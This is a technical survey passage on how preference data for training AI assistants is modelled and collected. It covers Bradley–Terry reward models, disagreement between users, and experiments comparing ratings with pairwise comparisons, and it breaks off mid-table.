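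RLHF has a further difficulty because evaluators normally compare answers to the same question. No chain of comparisons connects an answer about ibuprofen with one about income tax, so each question has its own unknown zero. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences between models exactly when they differ by a common scale factor and a constant that can vary from question to question. Anchors for the ibuprofen question therefore can't set the zero for the tax question.

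An option that exists for every question, such as giving no answer, could serve as an anchor with little extra work. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) includes an "outside option" of this kind in its model and gives it a value of zero for every user. An answer ranked below no answer would then have a negative value. The weakness is that giving no answer isn't equally harmless for every question, since it does little harm when someone asks for a poem but could be disastrous when someone asks about an overdose.

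Whether the zero matters depends on the decision. Training an assistant to prefer the best available answer doesn't require it, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer is best. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a model that can choose among options or abstain, and reports that fixing the zero didn't change which option the model chose and could only affect when it abstained. A developer who wants to withhold bad answers, or discard pairs in which both answers are bad, also needs to know where the zero is.

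The absolute quality of the answers in a pair also affects how useful the pair is for training. *AIR* (2025) compared preference pairs with similar gaps but different absolute scores. Training on pairs of good answers, such as a 9 and a 7, gave benchmark scores about 9 points higher on average than training on pairs such as a 3 and a 1. A developer can't distinguish these two kinds of pair from comparisons alone.

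### What the fitted scores mean when the model is false

So far, some set of latent scores has always reproduced the win rates. Pukdee and colleagues also work out what training recovers when no such scores exist. Let p be the true win rate for a pair and q the rate that the fitted model predicts. Bradley–Terry training, they prove, minimises the average over pairs of

p ln (p / q) + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

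This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q predicts events that happen at rate p. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Given enough comparisons, training finds scores that fit exactly if they exist. Otherwise, it finds the closest approximation, which depends on which pairs the developer collected.

Suppose that W beats X, X beats Y and W beats Y, each 73% of the time. No scores fit these rates exactly, because a 73% win rate implies a gap of 1, and two such gaps would have W beating Y 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted gap between W and X is 0.68. If W and Y appear together ten times as often as the other pairs, it is 0.53, and if they hardly ever appear together, it is close to 1. A developer could therefore get three different gaps from the same physicians with the same opinions, depending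 on how often each pair was compared.

In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 points when it wasn't. Some of the error in the second case would remain even with unlimited data.

They also say the model is safe if, for a given question, the winning and losing answers are statistically independent, so that knowing the loser doesn't help predict the winner. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often it appears as a winner than as a loser. A developer can make the answers independent by drawing good and bad ones from separate sources. The condition fails badly if someone produces the better answer by editing the worse one.

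### A spelling slip and a dangerous error

Whitfill and Slocum use an example of this kind to argue that win rates measure the wrong thing. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. The better answer wins nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally large.

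Their main theorem is that no algorithm can always pick the best available model if it sees only which of two answers to the same question is better, however many such comparisons it gets. This doesn't depend on any model of noise. The proof needs two models and two prompts, say the ibuprofen question and a request for a birthday poem. The first model gives the better medical answer, and the second writes the better poem. A developer running a health service prefers the first model, and a developer selling greetings cards prefers the second. Both developers agree on which medical answer and which poem is better, so they supply identical comparisons. Any algorithm must therefore return the same model to both, and one developer gets the model it doesn't prefer.

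The argument is sound, but it applies only if the developer has to trade one prompt against the other. If a single model could give the better answer to both, the two developers would want the same model. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs are common, since 27% of the prompts they tracked in one training run ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. An evaluator could be asked whether it is worse to get the ibuprofen answer wrong or to write a dull poem, or ten dull poems. This is still a pairwise comparison that doesn't ask how much worse, but the two developers would answer it differently. So the proof rules out recovering the importance of different questions from the comparisons developers usually collect, but not from every kind of ordinal data.

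One reply is that real choices are noisy, and the noise carries information about strength of preference because people rarely get important differences wrong and often get trivial ones wrong. The spelling example shows that this can fail, because people also make few errors on trivial differences that are easy to see.

Comparisons with a third answer can show whether a lopsided preference reflects a large difference in quality. Suppose W beats X 73% of the time and beats a misspelt copy of itself 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap between W and the copy is then 4.6, which implies that the copy should beat X only 3% of the time. If physicians actually prefer the copy to X about 70% of the time, the gap of 4.6 measured how easy the misspelling was to spot, and the loss of quality was tiny. A dangerous version of W, by contrast, would lose to X almost every time. The noise does contain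 information about strength here, but the analyst needs comparisons with a variety of opponents to extract it, and a dataset with one pair per question doesn't include them.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested the reply on data, using evaluators' statements of how much they would pay for the better of two answers. The stated values were more tightly bunched, with thinner tails, than the logistic curve they say Bradley–Terry implies. This is weak evidence, because under Bradley–Terry the noise around each pair's gap is logistic, but the gaps themselves can be spread across pairs in any way. They also found that a model trained on the stated values predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This suggests that choices miss some of what people mean by strength of preference, but the figure probably overstates how much they miss, because only the first model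 was trained to predict sums of money.

Other signs of hesitation may help show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann and Keim, 2025) uses response times and agreement between annotators. It describes such signals as often noisy and confounded, since a slow response may mean that the choice was close or just that an answer was long. The method therefore uses only relative differences in the signal to rank comparisons by strength, and in the paper's tests it learned from fewer comparisons. So the reply seems partly right, in that hesitation carries some information about strength, but a standard Bradley–Terry fit to one judgement per pair is a poor way to recover it.

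### When users want different things

Noise is harder to interpret when it comes from differences between people. Suppose the users themselves vote on X, which gives the warning about ibuprofen, and Y, which advises seeing a doctor. For 70% of users, X is worth 0.3 more than Y on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 30% have a kidney condition, and for them Y is worth 1.0 more. Averaged over all users, the first group contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in favor of X and the second contributes 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 in favor of Y, so Y is the better answer for the population as a whole.

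Each user votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β, the inverse temperature, multiplies the difference in value. A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a user who gains 0.3 from X votes for it 82% of the time, and a user who gains 1.0 from Y votes for X less than 1% of the time. X's share of the vote is

0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 57%

X wins, and a reward model trained on these votes will favour it. The minority's stake is more than three times as large as the majority's, but it shifts each member's probability of voting for their preferred option 49 percentage points from an even split, compared with 32 for the majority. Once someone is nearly certain to choose Y, caring more about it barely changes how they vote.

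Noisier voters would have given a better result. At β = 1, Y wins 52% of the votes, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle, which makes votes roughly proportional to the strength of preference. As β rises, the vote turns into majority rule. Training evaluators to be more consistent could therefore make this problem worse.

Aouad and colleagues show that standard fitting gives too little weight to users with strong preferences, and in the limit ignores users who are never in doubt. They propose a fitting method that uses only which answer the majority prefers in each kind of pair. If users' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average value, so the method recovers the right order. With simulated users based on real people, whose tastes were not made symmetric, the method cut disagreement with the population's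 true preferences from 12% to 8%. It fails in the ibuprofen example, where a large group slightly prefers one answer and a small group strongly prefers the other.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which pairs the developer shows. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a proof that Bradley–Terry fitting, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of votes it wins against a randomly drawn rival. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love, and it can change when the mix of rivals changes. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The same paper estimated preferences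 from 1,519 survey questions and found that a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad the outcome can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what a method selects, in the worst possible population. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

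(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited users. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. A population that produces the bound is easy to construct. Let 2.5% of users gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 97.5% gain 0.01 from every answer except the special one. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. The special answer is worth 0.025 on average and the others 0.010 each, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it, so with many answers a method will almost certainly pick one of the others.

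| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 |
| Bradley–Terry fitting, free choice of answer | Between about β and order β² |
| Bradley–Terry fitting, assistant kept close to its starting point | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning, with or without that restriction | About β/2 |

The restriction matters because fitting gives up accuracy on rarely compared pairs, and an assistant that must stay close to its starting point may have to choose between those answers. The distortion has no upper limit if the developer's choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. Nash learning drops the reward score and trains the assistant to do as well as possible in comparisons against any permitted rival. Its guarantee is the best possible but still allows a large loss when β is high. These are worst cases, and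 the loss in the ibuprofen example is smaller, a factor of 0.30 / 0.21, or about 1.4.

Asking each user more than once about the same pair gets around the impossibility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that ranking models by average value takes a number of repeats per user and task of order log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average value between any two models. No method can do with a lower order. The reason lies in a way of writing one user's difference in value as a sum:

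difference = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + ...]

Here p is the chance that this user prefers the first model and q is 1 − p. The term p³ is the chance of preferring the first model three times in a row, and three repeats are enough to estimate it without bias. With d repeats, the analyst can estimate the first d terms, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. Estimating each user's difference separately and then averaging does much worse. A user who makes the same choice every time produces an infinite estimate, and capping the estimates introduces a bias that takes on the order of 1/gap² repeats to overcome.

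The number of repeats needed can be large even though it grows only logarithmically. In the ibuprofen example, the sum puts Y ahead of X only at the 21st term, because the terms shrink slowly for users who are nearly certain. Aiyer and Shao also give a randomised version that uses few repeats on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one simulation, although some users must still supply many.

Existing data falls well short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite 240,000 votes from LM Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. The votes came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that repeated choices are independent, but people who remember their last choice may repeat it, and a slight preference would then look like a strong one.

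### Indifference and disagreement

A forced choice also doesn't show whether evaluators had any preference. This matters for grading because two answers that everyone finds equally good should get the same grade, but if people are split over which is better, each answer may deserve an A from one group and a D from the other.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* assumes that an evaluator who has no preference but must choose tosses a fair coin. A 70% to 30% vote could then come from a population in which 60% have no preference and split evenly, while the other 40% all prefer the first answer. It could also come from a population in which everyone has a preference. An even vote could come from any of the following populations.

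| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with an earlier choice | Would choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can distinguish the opposed camps from the other two populations by asking the same people twice, and indifference from wavering by offering a "no preference" button. Telling all three apart requires both, but doing this with a small sample could be enough to interpret a much larger set of ordinary votes.

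It is optimistic to assume that undecided evaluators choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they tend to click the answer on the left, or the longer one, forced choices can misstate even which answer people prefer overall. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) likewise distinguishes an evaluator's state of mind from the responses a format permits, since the two can differ when the format is restrictive.

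Even a "no preference" button leaves some ambiguity. A physician may press it because W and X are equally good, or because W is more complete, X is clearer, and there is no obvious way to weigh completeness against clarity. Only the first is a reason to give them the same grade.

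## Theory: when a coarser judgement gives a better estimate

A developer who has a physician's ratings of W and X can turn them into a comparison by noting which number is higher, but can't turn a comparison back into ratings. Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data can't add information about an unknown quantity. This seems to imply that ratings are never worse than comparisons.

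Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accept the inequality but reject that conclusion. The inequality applies to comparisons computed from ratings, but a person who sees two answers side by side doesn't have to rate each one privately and subtract. Seeing W next to X may draw the physician's attention to the missing advice about paracetamol, and a strict mood affects the judgement of both answers alike. In their crowd experiments, direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons computed from ratings. Asking people for comparisons instead of ratings can therefore improve an estimate, even though discarding detail from ratings they have already given can't help an analyst who uses the data well.

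### How much less noisy a comparison has to be

Suppose a physician's rating of an answer is its latent score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c, and answers W and X have almost equal latent scores. The difference between one rating of W and one rating of X has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_c, so its Fisher information about the difference between their latent scores is 1/(2σ_c²).

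Now suppose the physician forms the same two ratings privately and reports only which is higher. The information in a yes-or-no result is the square of the rate at which its probability changes with the true difference, divided by the variance of the result. For near-equal answers the rate is 0.399/(√2 × σ_c), where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre, and the variance is 1/4. So

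information in the comparison = (0.399² / 0.25) × 1/(2σ_c²) = (2/π) × 1/(2σ_c²)

The comparison keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the two ratings. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the same fraction for any normally distributed reading when an observer records only whether it falls above or below the centre of the distribution. Recording only this also removes nearly all information about the distribution's width. When two answers are equally good, the physicians' votes split evenly whether they are careful or careless, whereas their repeated ratings would scatter more if they were careless.

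If judging side by side lowers the standard deviation of the noise in the perceived difference to σ_o, the comparison carries (2/π)/σ_o² units of information. That is more than the two ratings carry when σ_o is less than 0.80 × √2 × σ_c, which means comparing must cut the standard deviation of the noise by more than about 20%.

This calculation matches one comparison with two ratings because both require the physician to read two answers. The required cut changes if the developer pays per judgement or has many answers to score.

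| What the developer holds equal | Cut needed with two answers | Cut needed with many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers read | 20% | 44% |
| Number of judgements given | None | 20% |

Ratings do better when there are many answers because an analyst can compare each answer's rating with all the others, while a pairwise comparison links only two answers. The table assumes that all the answers are nearly equal, that the developer spreads the comparisons evenly over the pairs, and that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

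A comparison loses more information about the size of the gap between two answers when they clearly differ. If comparing private ratings would put the better answer ahead 84% of the time, the comparison keeps 44% of that information, and at 98% it keeps 13%. Reducing the noise in comparisons doesn't always help, because it also makes the result more predictable. Once the better answer wins about 94% of the time, any further reduction makes the comparison less informative about the gap. So if ratings would already put the better answer ahead more than about 78% of the time, no reduction in noise can make one direct comparison as informative about the gap as two ratings. For a developer who needs only the order, reducing noise always helps, because it makes the order more reliable.

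### The minimax theorem

Shah and colleagues' theorem covers many items whose scores may differ widely. It concerns the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true scores are the ones that suit it least. With enough judgements, the risk per item is

ratings: d × σ_c² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

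Here d is the number of items and n is the number of judgements, which the developer spreads evenly over the items or the pairs. The noise terms σ_c and σ_o have the same meaning as before. The remaining symbol, κ, depends on how far apart the items can be. If no score lies more than B from the average, two items can differ by at most 2B, and

κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. Φ(2B/σ_o) is therefore the win rate of the best possible item against the worst possible one. If even that pair is close to an even match, κ is near its maximum of 1/4, and it shrinks towards 0 as the match becomes more lopsided.

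The risk depends on d and n in the same way for both formats. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) therefore conclude in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that a developer can choose between the formats using only σ_o, σ_c and B, whatever the number of items or judgements. They leave the exact boundary between the two choices to future work.

The constants leave that boundary very uncertain. Comparisons are certain to be better only if the upper limit on their risk is below the risk for ratings, and ratings are certain to be better only if the lower limit for comparisons is above it. With κ at 1/4, comparisons are certain to be better when the ratio σ_o/σ_c is less than 0.11, and ratings when it is more than 71. If B equals σ_o, the undecided range is 0.01 to 237. The ratio is 1.41 for an evaluator who merely compares private ratings, and the calculation for many near-equal answers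 puts the boundary at 1.13. Both are well inside the undecided range, as any realistic case would be.

The upper limit seems especially loose. When B and σ_o are both 1, the limit on the risk per item is about 10,000 × d/n, but in the 2015 paper's simulations the multiplier was never more than about 9. The theorem is more useful as evidence that the number of items doesn't matter than as a guide to choosing a format. Shah and colleagues recommend choosing a format by running a small trial in which people judge items with known scores in each format, so that the developer can measure the noise directly.

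The accuracy of comparisons also depends on which pairs are shown, a choice that ratings don't require. The 2015 paper proves that comparing every item with one common reference is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. But if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, or if a single pair connects two large groups, the worst-case error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items. A developer could easily lose more accuracy by choosing pairs poorly than by choosing the wrong format.

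### Evaluators who use the scale differently

The theorem also assumes that all evaluators share one rating scale. If some are stricter than others, comparisons have a further advantage, because an evaluator's strictness doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer.

In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) calculate how much harder it is to rank answers when people only mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable and their strictness is unknown. In their model everyone agrees on the order of the answers and nobody makes mistakes, but each evaluator has a personal threshold that the developer doesn't know. A lenient physician accepts both W and X and a strict one rejects both, so the developer can learn which is better only from a physician whose threshold lies between them.

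Suppose m evaluators judge n answers, m is much larger than n, and the thresholds have the same distribution as the qualities of the answers. Two rankings that both fit all the ratings can then differ, on average, by a total of about 2n²/m places summed over all the answers. For 100 answers, it takes about 10,000 evaluators to reduce this total to 2, which is the effect of swapping two neighbouring answers. A single evaluator who never errs could sort the same answers completely with at most 573 comparisons.

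A finer scale helps in proportion to its number of thresholds. Grades from A to E have four, so about 2,500 evaluators would be enough if each person's four thresholds were independent. Poorly placed thresholds increase the number of evaluators needed, which roughly doubles, for example, if the thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range of quality but all the answers belong to the upper half.

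The model overstates the advantage of comparisons over ratings. In the model, the expected number of evaluators needed to order even two answers perfectly from ratings is infinite, because the answers can be almost identical and a threshold then hardly ever falls between them. But anyone who compares these two answers in the model orders them correctly, whereas a real physician would be guessing. Ratings also require far fewer evaluators if the developer can accept some error. If the number of evaluators is proportional to the number of answers, the average answer is within a fixed number of places of its true rank. Unknown thresholds are therefore mainly a problem for developers who want to make fine distinctions.

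*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that even when people distort a numeric scale in unknown ways, their ratings can hold useful information beyond the order in which each person puts the items. Many researchers had concluded that only the order was worth keeping. Suppose a lenient physician would rate answer W 0.9 and answer X 0.8, and a strict one would rate them 0.3 and 0.2. Each physician rates only one of the answers, assigned at random. Neither has ranked anything, so an analyst who keeps only rankings has to guess which answer is better. Picking the answer with the higher rating is no better than guessing, because the lenient physician's rating is always higher.

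Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-rated answer with a probability that increases with the gap g between the ratings, for instance

probability = 1/2 + g / [2(1 + g)]

If the lenient physician rates W, the gap is 0.7 and the rule picks W 71% of the time. If the lenient physician rates X, the gap is 0.5 and the rule picks W 33% of the time. On average, the rule is right 52% of the time. It does better than guessing whatever the distortions, provided that each person gives better answers higher ratings. No rule without a random element can guarantee this.

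The advantage is small here, and either physician could have identified the better answer with certainty by comparing the two. So the result supports keeping numbers that people have already given, but only weakly supports asking for new ones. Wang and Shah also limit the result to careful work such as peer review, because crowd workers' ratings in quick tasks may not match how they would rank the items.

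### What a degree of preference means

In a graded comparison, the evaluator also says how much better one answer is, using labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". One natural theory is that the evaluator forms a noisy impression of the difference and says "much better" when that impression passes a threshold. On this theory, if the answers are nearly equal and the thresholds are chosen optimally, a plain comparison keeps 64% of the information in the impression, while a scale with four labels keeps 88%, one with five keeps 92% and one with eight keeps 97%. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) shows that, once there are many labels, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their number. If the theory is right, a developer therefore has little reason to offer more than about five labels.

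In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue for graded labels without assuming thresholds. They turn each label into a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". They assume only that the labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Plain votes, coded as 0 and 1, meet this condition if the voters are a random sample.

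They prove that replacing plain votes with any other unbiased labels never increases the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The result holds because a developer could turn every label of 0.75 into a vote by tossing a coin weighted 75 to 25, which would add noise and no information. If 80% of people prefer W to X, plain votes have a variance of 0.16. If 60% choose W and 40% answer "same", which counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee a better model, though the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained did improve with finer labels.

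Biased labels can be worse than plain votes. Suppose 90% of people prefer W to X, but every evaluator marks W "slightly better". The reward model will learn a gap of 1.1, which corresponds to 75%, instead of the 2.2 implied by the votes, and more data won't correct the error. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling evaluators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. They argue that such judgements can be right on average, citing a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. But the contestants were guessing a number, which evaluators who write "slightly better" are not doing unless they have been given that instruction.

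Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach the opposite conclusion, that discarding the degrees can give a more accurate ranking. In their model, a graded comparison produces a whole number k, which is positive if the first answer wins and negative if the second does, and larger in size for a stronger preference. Its probability is

P(k) = exp[φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k)] / (the sum of the same expression over all possible k)

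Here γ is the true gap between the answers, and φ is an increasing function that makes the better answer more likely to win. The function ψ sets how common each degree is, and takes the same value for k and −k. Now consider only the cases in which the first answer wins. The factor exp[φ(γ)] is the same for every positive k, so it cancels:

P(k, given that the first answer wins) = exp[ψ(k)] / {exp[ψ(1)] + ... + exp[ψ(K)]}

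where K is the strongest degree. The gap γ no longer appears. Once we know who won, the degree reveals nothing more about how far apart the answers are. In this model the degrees are noise by assumption.

Xu and colleagues then compare adding up the signed degrees with adding up only the signs, which amounts to counting wins. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer W to X, and half of those on each side say "much better" (counted as 2) while the rest say "slightly better" (counted as 1). Adding up the degrees then takes about 12% more comparisons than counting wins to be equally sure of the order. With four degrees and evaluators almost evenly split, it can take up to 41% more, even if stronger degrees are never more common than weaker ones. The theorem applies only once there are enough comparisons. With few, the wins often tie, and the analysis treats a tie as a failure to find the order.

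This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. An analyst who knew the degrees were noise would ignore them, so having them would do no harm. Counting does worse with them because it treats every "much better" as worth two wins.

The two theorems don't contradict each other either, because they describe different evaluators. If the degree doesn't depend on the gap, votes for the first answer have some fixed average label a and votes for the second have another, b. When a share p of people prefer the first answer, the average label is

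a × p + b × (1 − p)

This equals p for every pair only if a is 1 and b is 0, in which case the labels are plain votes. So evaluators who behave as Xu and colleagues assume can't give graded labels that are unbiased in Liu and colleagues' sense. The disagreement is about what people mean by the degrees they give, and experiments are needed to settle it.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on the threshold theory, using a logistic curve for the noise and learning the thresholds from the data. Under this theory, evaluators might, for example, say "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 2 units. A developer can check the theory's predictions against those of Xu and colleagues.

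| Share who prefer W | "Much better" among votes for W | "Much better" among votes against W |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 24% |
| 73% | 37% | 18% |
| 95% | 77% | 14% |

Under Xu and colleagues' model, all six percentages in the last two columns would be the same. An evaluator who wrongly preferred the dangerous answer Z to W would be as likely to say "much better" as one who preferred W. That seems implausible for careful physicians, but it could be roughly true of crowd workers whose use of "much better" depends more on personal habit than on the answers.

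The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Xu and colleagues show that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and scores that GPT-4 assigned to other models' answers, but the threshold theory also fits that pattern. Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the degree to within one step for about 85% of new comparisons. This suggests that degrees do depend on the gap, although a test that allows an error of one step is fairly lenient.

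Xu and colleagues also compared counting wins with adding up rating differences, using the ratings that users of a film website gave to pairs of popular films. Counting wins predicted other users' preferences more accurately. But the test scored each method by how often it predicted which film a user would prefer, which is what a count of wins estimates. Adding up the differences estimates the average strength of preference, which may be what the developer needs. In the earlier example, where 30% of users have a kidney condition, X got 57% of the votes although Y was better for the population as a whole. If the users with the condition say "much better", counted as 3, and everyone else says "slightly better", counted as 1, Y averages 1.02 points per voter and X averages 0.58.

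Liu and colleagues' guideline would remove this advantage, because it makes the labels unbiased by turning them into forecasts of the vote. Such forecasts, like the win rates in Whitfill and Slocum's example, can't show whether an error is a spelling slip or a dangerous mistake.

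## Experiments that put the same question in different formats

Whether comparisons give better estimates than ratings depends on how much noise people add in each format, which only experiments can measure. In the experiments described here, people judged the same items but gave their answers in different formats. Most of the judges were crowd workers or students, and only a few tasks had a correct answer to check against.

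### Circles, cities and piano notes

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who earned 20 cents and were randomly assigned to rate or compare. Raters estimated, for example, how much of a box a circle filled, or how many miles apart two cities were. The others said which of two circles was bigger, or which two cities were farther apart. The researchers turned the raters' numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

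| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, derived from ratings | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Misspelt words in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
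| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and image relevance are matters of opinion, so "error" in those rows means how often workers contradicted each other. On taglines, they contradicted each other nearly as often as they would have by guessing.

The figures come from the study's final version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and some differ a lot from those published in 2014. The 2014 version reported a 46% error for ratings of city distances, compared with 20% in the final version, which made comparisons look far better. For taglines, it reported a slightly lower error for comparisons (29%) than for ratings (31%), while in the final version ratings have the slightly lower error.

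The remaining differences are mostly small. Among the five tasks with a correct answer, only circles and piano notes show a difference of more than two standard errors, assuming that 50 workers did each version and each item appeared in one pair. Even these two differences may fall short of that threshold, because answers from the same worker are probably not independent.

People who compared items finished every task sooner than people who rated them, but they probably gave about half as many answers, because the comparison version presented the same items in pairs. Ten photographs, for example, would require ten age estimates but only five comparisons. If so, comparing took less time per item, but a single comparison took longer than a single rating in five of the seven tasks.

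The error rates also allow a rough estimate of how much noise comparing removes. If all the pairs in a task were equally hard, comparing would have cut the noise in the perceived difference by 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for misspellings, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. By the earlier calculation for two nearly equal items, a comparison must cut the noise by about 20% to give as much information about the size of the gap as two ratings. The cut for piano notes is well above that. The cut for circles is larger still, but the ratings already put 83% of circle pairs in the right order, and at that level one comparison can't match two ratings however much noise it removes. Comparing therefore clearly helped people order the circles but wasn't necessarily the better way to measure them.

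Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately than ratings did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for ratings on misspellings, and 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes. Comparisons had a smaller advantage in the squared error of the estimates, which was 0.44 for comparisons and 0.51 for ratings on piano notes, and practically equal on misspellings.

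For city distances, the pooled ratings had a tau of 0.09, against 0.55 for comparisons. This is hard to believe, because a tau of 0.09 means that about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order, while individual raters got only 20% wrong by the revised figures. The pooled results are identical in the 2014 and 2015 versions of the paper, so they may still be based on the data behind the old individual error rate of 46%.

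### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the best-known experiment of this kind on AI feedback, reported that ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers disagree about 60% of the time. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared 500 pairs of the same answers, with the option of calling them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them. They then converted the ratings into a verdict on each pair, counting equal ratings as "equal".

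The 60% is a share of all 500 pairs and includes every case in which one format produced a tie and the other didn't.

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% |
| Both "equal" | 13% |
| One "equal", the other picks a winner | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Contradictions made up 14% of the pairs. Ties were common partly because the ratings were bunched, with about 80% of answers scoring above 4. Still, the formats didn't agree well. When both gave a winner, the winners were opposite about a third of the time, and kappa calculated from all the verdicts is only 0.11.

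It is less clear that the format caused this, because different people did the rating and the comparing. In the same study, when four workers all made comparisons, the fourth worker's agreement with the majority of the other three was 63%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement between the ratings and the comparisons, scored the same way, was also 63%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since two verdicts that each combine three people should agree more often than one person agrees with a group. The format may therefore have added some disagreement, but much of the 60% seems to reflect how often crowd workers disagree about such answers in any format.

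In a third format, people saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings gave a different verdict from separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. That is plausible, but the same caution applies here, because the experiment had no second round of separate ratings to show how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

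It is also unclear which features of the answers matter. Length doesn't seem to, since preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Pairs that got opposite verdicts had closer ratings than pairs that got the same verdict, but random error would also produce this pattern. The paper's abstract gives a more specific explanation, that people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. Yet in one of the paper's examples, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and the people rating marked it down. The explanations come from few cases, so even the direction of this effect is unsettled.

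The researchers also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from that period, as a judge. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, and they favoured opposite answers in 9% of the pairs. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded "equal" if the model's choice changed, which happened in 47% of pairs. Many of its ties therefore didn't mean that it judged the answers equally good. An AI judge that rates one answer at a time can't change its choice when the order is swapped, so the advantage of comparisons over ratings in some human experiments may not carry over to AI judges.

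The choice of format also affected how good a trained system appeared to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. Crowd workers then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, on 553 instructions. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca-7B's win rate.

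| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
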